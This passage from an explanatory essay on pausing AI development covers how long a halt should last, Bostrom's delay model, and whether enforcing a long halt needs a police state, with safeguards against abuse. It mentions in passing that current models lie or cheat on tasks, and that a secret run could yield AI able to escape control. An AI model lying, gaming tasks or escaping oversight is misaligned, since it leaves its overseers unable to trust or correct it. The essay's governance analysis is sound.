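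Carlsmith considers several ways around this. The two sides could share their methods openly, but the leader would give up much of its advantage. They could rely on AI systems to examine the evidence, if both trusted those systems, or look for reviewers from more neutral countries. They could also refuse to approve any new steps, which would protect their secrets but leave them no safe way to restart. The six-month case avoids the problem because nobody has to approve anything before training resumes. In the open-ended case, inspectors might learn more about the companies' methods when training restarts than they did while it was banned.

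### How long a halt should last

The best length for a halt depends on what people would do with the time. Scher and colleagues want to be ready for a halt lasting decades because they expect alignment to be hard. Developers still cannot reliably stop today's models from lying or cheating on tasks, which should be easier than controlling a superintelligence. AI systems might speed up safety research, but the early ones may be too weak to solve alignment, and stronger ones may be unsafe to use. Scher and colleagues also think governments would want at least several years to deal with problems such as unemployment, even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

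Some advocates of a long halt, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, would use the time to make human researchers more intelligent. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains. He would rather have AI systems do much of the safety research. That would take less time, but the halt would have to leave those systems enough computing power.

Carlsmith thinks at least a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile if governments could enforce it well. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, at about 0.1%. Even if superintelligence would prevent both, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the first years of delay to do this easily, because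 researchers would start with the easiest problems. But he doubts a halt could last for decades.

Bostrom argues that long delays rarely benefit people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a safe superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by curing disease and aging. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk that it would kill everyone was below about 97%.

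Governments can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's simplest model, the best delay in years is:

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (d + r) ÷ (d − s)]

Here p is the initial risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, d is the current yearly death rate and s is the death rate after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Bostrom sets d at 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. Carlsmith thinks this rate is too high. The table shows the best delay for both death rates.

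| Risk at the start | Risk falls 10% a year, 2.5% die | Risk falls 10% a year, 0.75% die | Risk falls 50% a year, 2.5% die | Risk falls 50% a year, 0.75% die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 25 years | 4.6 years | 6.4 years |

Carlsmith's death rate is better for delays of up to about a decade, because it is close to the share of people who actually die each year. It becomes less realistic over 20 years or more, as today's population ages. Within ten years, 7% of people alive today would die at Carlsmith's rate, compared with 22% at Bostrom's. Bostrom's conclusion that the best delay is usually under ten years therefore depends heavily on a death rate that seems too high for that period. When safety research progresses rapidly, though, the best delay is only a few years at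 either rate. When progress is very slow, such as 1% a year, and the starting risk is 20%, no delay is justified at either rate.

Bostrom's model also deliberately leaves out future generations, which Carlsmith calls "a morally glaring omission". Anyone who gives future people much weight should accept a longer delay if it makes their existence more likely. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom rejects Bostrom's position as accelerationism. That label fits Bostrom's advice to develop AI quickly at first, but Bostrom also recommends slowing down before the final step.

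Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the real system. In his more detailed models, the best pause at that stage often lasts between a few months and a few years. He most favors a pause in which a leading developer uses up its own head start, because it needs no inspectors and ends when a competitor catches up. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centers were idle.

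That proposal resembles the six-month case but would begin much later than MIRI would like, after developers had trained a model that might be dangerous. The pause might last only a few months, but inspectors would need to monitor inference from the first day and keep anyone from stealing the finished model.

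## Judging whether a long halt needs a police state

Some critics think that enforcing a halt for decades would take a police state. Matthew Barnett made the case in 2023 in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Nora Belrose, who also argued against a pause that year, warned that a world government strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

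1. Training becomes cheap enough for a small group to build dangerous AI.
2. The gain from cheating stays large, so some groups keep trying.
3. Only pervasive surveillance can stop small groups.
4. A long enough halt therefore needs something like a global police state.

Matthew Barnett applies the police-state argument to halts of "more than a few decades" and says he is uncertain. He adds that member countries might have to go to war with countries that refused to join. Distrust created by a police state might also outlast the halt, much as East Germans still vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do. He takes no firm position on a brief pause. In a six-month pause, a banned training run would need at least 80,000 H100s, so no small group could attempt one.

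### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Matthew Barnett's picture of a global police state comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

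In Bostrom's main example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could ban research in nuclear physics, but the secret would leak or someone would rediscover it. It could confiscate all the glass, but that would take police raids, paid informants and constant monitoring, and many cities would still be destroyed. Bostrom considers it lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

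He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop every individual, no institution reliably settles the gravest disputes between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity.

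Bostrom describes what sufficiently good policing might look like. Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's GDP.

Bostrom does not recommend building a mass surveillance system. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true and gives no overall verdict on surveillance. A reader's comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often miss this, since Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for certain "black balls" (technologies that destroy civilization by default), such as a germ that one person could use to kill billions. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and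 warns against relying too much on governance. Anyone who uses the hypothesis against an AI halt therefore has to show that AI is, or will become, a technology that makes mass surveillance necessary.

### When small groups could train dangerous AI

Matthew Barnett's main evidence that training will become cheap is the human brain. From an estimate of the brain's computing power, he concludes that someone should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, for around $1 million. MIRI's draft sets its ban at the same level. The brain also runs on 12 watts, so the trained system might fit on a consumer device. The brain's example shows that such efficiency is physically possible, but not how long researchers would take to reach it.

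That depends on how fast methods and chips improve during the halt. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP today, so that a violator with one year needs 79,000 H100s. The table shows how many years would pass before $500,000, the 2025 price of 16 H100s, bought enough computing to do the same job in a year:

| Progress in training methods | Chips stop improving | Price of computing halves every 2.5 years |
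|---|---|---|
| Usual pace (3x a year) | 8 years | 6 years |
| A quarter of the usual pace | 31 years | 15 years |
| 8% of the usual pace | 97 years | 23 years |
| None | Never | 31 years |

If nothing slowed progress, small groups would become a problem within a decade, much sooner than Matthew Barnett's estimate of a few decades. If a halt froze chip technology and slowed research to a quarter of its pace, that would take about 30 years, but one more advance as large as the transformer would shorten it by seven years.

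Whether training becomes this cheap therefore depends partly on what the halt restricts. Governments can freeze chip technology by controlling a few dozen plants, but slowing research that much for decades means monitoring thousands of scientists to delay monitoring millions of computer owners. MIRI's draft takes this approach, and its opponents can fairly object that it only replaces one kind of surveillance with another. Monitoring researchers is still far from a police state if the rules mostly cover funding, publication and the use of large clusters.

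### Would people keep trying?

Matthew Barnett's comparison with tax havens assumes that the reward for cheating stays enormous. Like Carlsmith's stag hunt, the model in *The Selfish Moratorium* suggests that a race may not be worth winning, because losing control of a superintelligence can be worse than winning is good. In a simple version, winning is worth 1, losing control costs c, and p is the chance of losing control. Racing then beats a halt worth 0 only if:

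1 − p > p × c

If racing carries a 10% chance of losing control of AI, it is worse than not racing when losing control is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. If the chance is 1%, losing control has to be more than 99 times as bad. A government that takes the danger seriously may therefore not want to cheat, however long the halt lasts.

This is less reassuring about small groups, because there are so many of them and some will think the danger is imaginary. In Bostrom's nuclear example, the violators want to destroy a city, which very few people do, whereas someone training a banned model might only want to get rich.

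As long as only states and large companies can train dangerous AI, watching ordinary citizens would do little good. Bostrom treats a race to superintelligence as a problem of bad incentives for a few powerful actors, and his remedy for such problems is stronger global governance. He doubts domestic surveillance would help much and thinks it could even worsen conflict between states.

### How much leakage a halt could tolerate

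Suppose small groups own 200,000 clusters that can break the limit, and one owner in a thousand tries each year. That makes 4,000 attempts over 20 years. To keep the chance of one or more successes below 10%, the authorities would have to stop 99.997% of them, which no police force could do without extraordinary powers. If only one owner in 100,000 tried each year, stopping 99.7% would be enough.

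Whether a long halt needs a police state depends mainly on how much harm a single violation could do. Bostrom thinks governments can tolerate a few polluters, because dangerous emissions take time to build up. But if a five-person team could make a germ that kills billions, governments couldn't tolerate even one such team, even if the work took a year. A secret AI training run could resemble either case. It might only reproduce a model that companies had trained before the halt, which the world would already have lived with. But if it produced AI that could improve itself and escape control, one run might be too many.

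The argument that a long halt needs a police state is the biggest problem for people who think any superintelligence would kill everyone, because they cannot tolerate any violations. Someone who mainly wants time for safety research can accept some violations, as long as illegal projects stay well behind.

Governments could enforce even a halt that allows no leakage without watching everyone, as long as dangerous runs still need unusual equipment. Bostrom suggests that the risk from engineered germs could be reduced by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. Governments could treat AI chips the same way and have people rent computing in monitored data centers. MIRI's draft would do much of this by moving every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into such facilities.

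This would stop working once an ordinary gaming computer was enough to violate the halt. Confiscating everyone's computers would be like confiscating all the glass in Bostrom's example, and Scher and colleagues already reject monitoring those computers. Governments would then have to end the halt, accept some violations or build something close to what Matthew Barnett describes.

### Replies to the argument

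Governments have held back other technologies for decades without watching everyone. American companies didn't start building any new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2013, partly because regulation made them expensive. Matthew Barnett himself cites American nuclear power as a case where rules are so strict that they amount to a ban. Many countries also prohibit human cloning and editing genes that children inherit. A Chinese researcher who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018 went to prison.

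Barnett's side can answer that nobody can hide a nuclear plant, and that cloning people would not make a country rich. The gene-editing ban also survived a violation because the violation harmed few people. These cases cover about 50 years at most, so they provide little evidence about longer bans. They show that a ban can slow a field even if it does not stop every attempt, because investors and talented people leave when they cannot legally make money from the work. That is fairly good evidence that a halt could last a few decades without a police state, but only while dangerous AI remains expensive to build.

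MIRI replies that power would become more concentrated without a halt. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse parts of their draft, because it centralizes AI infrastructure, monitors training and tracks researchers. But they expect that without a halt, a private company would probably build superintelligence with minimal public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also describes several ways very rapid technological progress could concentrate power. AI surveillance and lie detection could then help whoever held that power to keep it and impose their views permanently.

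This comparison leaves out regulated development, in which several companies keep competing. Matthew Barnett prefers licenses for deploying powerful AI and compulsory liability insurance. A halt also leaves existing AI available, including the video surveillance governments already use. A dictator could misuse a register of chip owners and researchers without any superintelligence. MIRI's reply is convincing if one company is about to build a superintelligence it can control, but it is weaker as a defense of emergency powers that have lasted 30 years.

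Finally, people and governments might end a halt before they accepted total surveillance. A commenter on Matthew Barnett's essay argued that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely for this reason. Barnett replied that about 26% of people worldwide already live in closed autocracies and that totalitarian states had enormous influence in the last century. Citizens of such countries could not vote to end a halt.

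Free countries could also become police states gradually or in a panic. Bostrom thinks people might accept more and more monitoring because it is convenient. In his nuclear example, he expects strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few great cities were destroyed. The reply still seems right about most democracies in calm times, but it concedes part of Barnett's case, because he also counts it as an objection if a halt is impossible to sustain.

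### Carlsmith's middle position

Carlsmith expects compute limits to work for some years but probably not for decades. Of the ways a halt could do more harm than good, he worries most that it could concentrate control of AI. Without a neutral regulator, rival countries might merge AI development into one international project, or a single country might enforce the rules through overwhelming military power. Either would put the most advanced AI in very few hands.

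Carlsmith also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian countries that ignored the rules or used the time to catch up. He grants that AI development without a halt concentrates power too, and that a halt could give societies time to strengthen their checks and balances. He does not try to settle which danger is greater.

Centralized control could be a bigger problem when MIRI's halt ends than while it lasts. During the halt, nobody is allowed to train more advanced AI. But one suggested condition for lifting it is a globally monitored development project, and whoever ran that project might restart with no competitors. A six-month halt avoids this problem because the same companies all resume training on the same day.

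### What safeguards can and cannot prevent

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that better engineering alone cannot resolve the conflict between controlling chips and protecting privacy and sovereignty. It warns that oppressive officials could misuse chip registries, leading AI companies could capture the regulator, and governments could suppress academic and open-source research. Chip controls therefore need legal and political safeguards as well as technical ones.

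*The LLM Mirage* (2026), which favors testing models for dangerous abilities over limiting compute, recommends narrow mandates, a meaningful way to contest decisions, and evaluators independent of AI companies. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, control by several countries, and transparency. Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before a surveillance system can operate, and each official sees only the information they need.

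| Safeguard | Abuse it can prevent | Abuse it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow legal powers | Using a search for chips to look for tax fraud or political opponents | Lawmakers widening the powers after a scare |
| Inspectors who develop no AI | Copying a competitor's methods or favoring their own models | Companies lobbying for rules that shut out smaller competitors |
| Joint control by rivals | One government turning inspections against the other | Both governments ignoring each other's abuses at home or shutting out third countries |
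| Privacy-preserving checks | Reading code, messages or customers' questions | Officials changing what the equipment looks for |
| Published reports | Quietly searching more places and watching more people | Abuses that officials classify or never record |
| Court review | Searches without evidence and penalties without a hearing | Abuse in countries where judges obey the government |

Joint control protects governments from each other much better than it protects their citizens. The United States and China would both notice if inspectors unfairly targeted their companies, but neither might object if the other used its list of researchers to find dissidents. Court review gives citizens some protection in countries with independent judges. Elsewhere, the best protection may be to collect less information. An inspector who knows only that a site's chips are running inference cannot tell the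 police what a customer asked the AI.

Carlsmith also suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and adding sunset clauses, which end a power automatically unless governments renew it. A sunset clause would suit the six-month halt because everyone knows when the inspectors should leave. In an open-ended halt, governments might renew the powers out of habit, and the records would keep growing.

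Bostrom warns that even a surveillance system kept on standby amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone may later switch it on. But he also thinks that a careful system built in calm times could prevent a worse one from being built in a crisis. This is a reason to write the safeguards before a halt begins, since frightened governments are unlikely to add them later.

### Questions to ask of any proposal

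Anyone assessing a proposed halt should ask:

1. What is the smallest cluster that can break the limit now, and how small will it be in ten years if research continues?
2. How much harm could one missed training run do?
3. Do inspectors mostly watch chips and factories, or people?
4. What evidence do they need before they can search a home or a private computer, and who can refuse them?
5. Do the people who enforce the halt also control advanced AI, or will they when it ends?
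6. Which records, equipment and legal powers disappear at the end, and who confirms that they are gone?
7. Who would gain power from AI without the halt, and could ordinary regulation restrain them?
8. At what point would members give up the halt instead of watching more people? A treaty could settle this in advance, for example by ruling out any monitoring of consumer computers.
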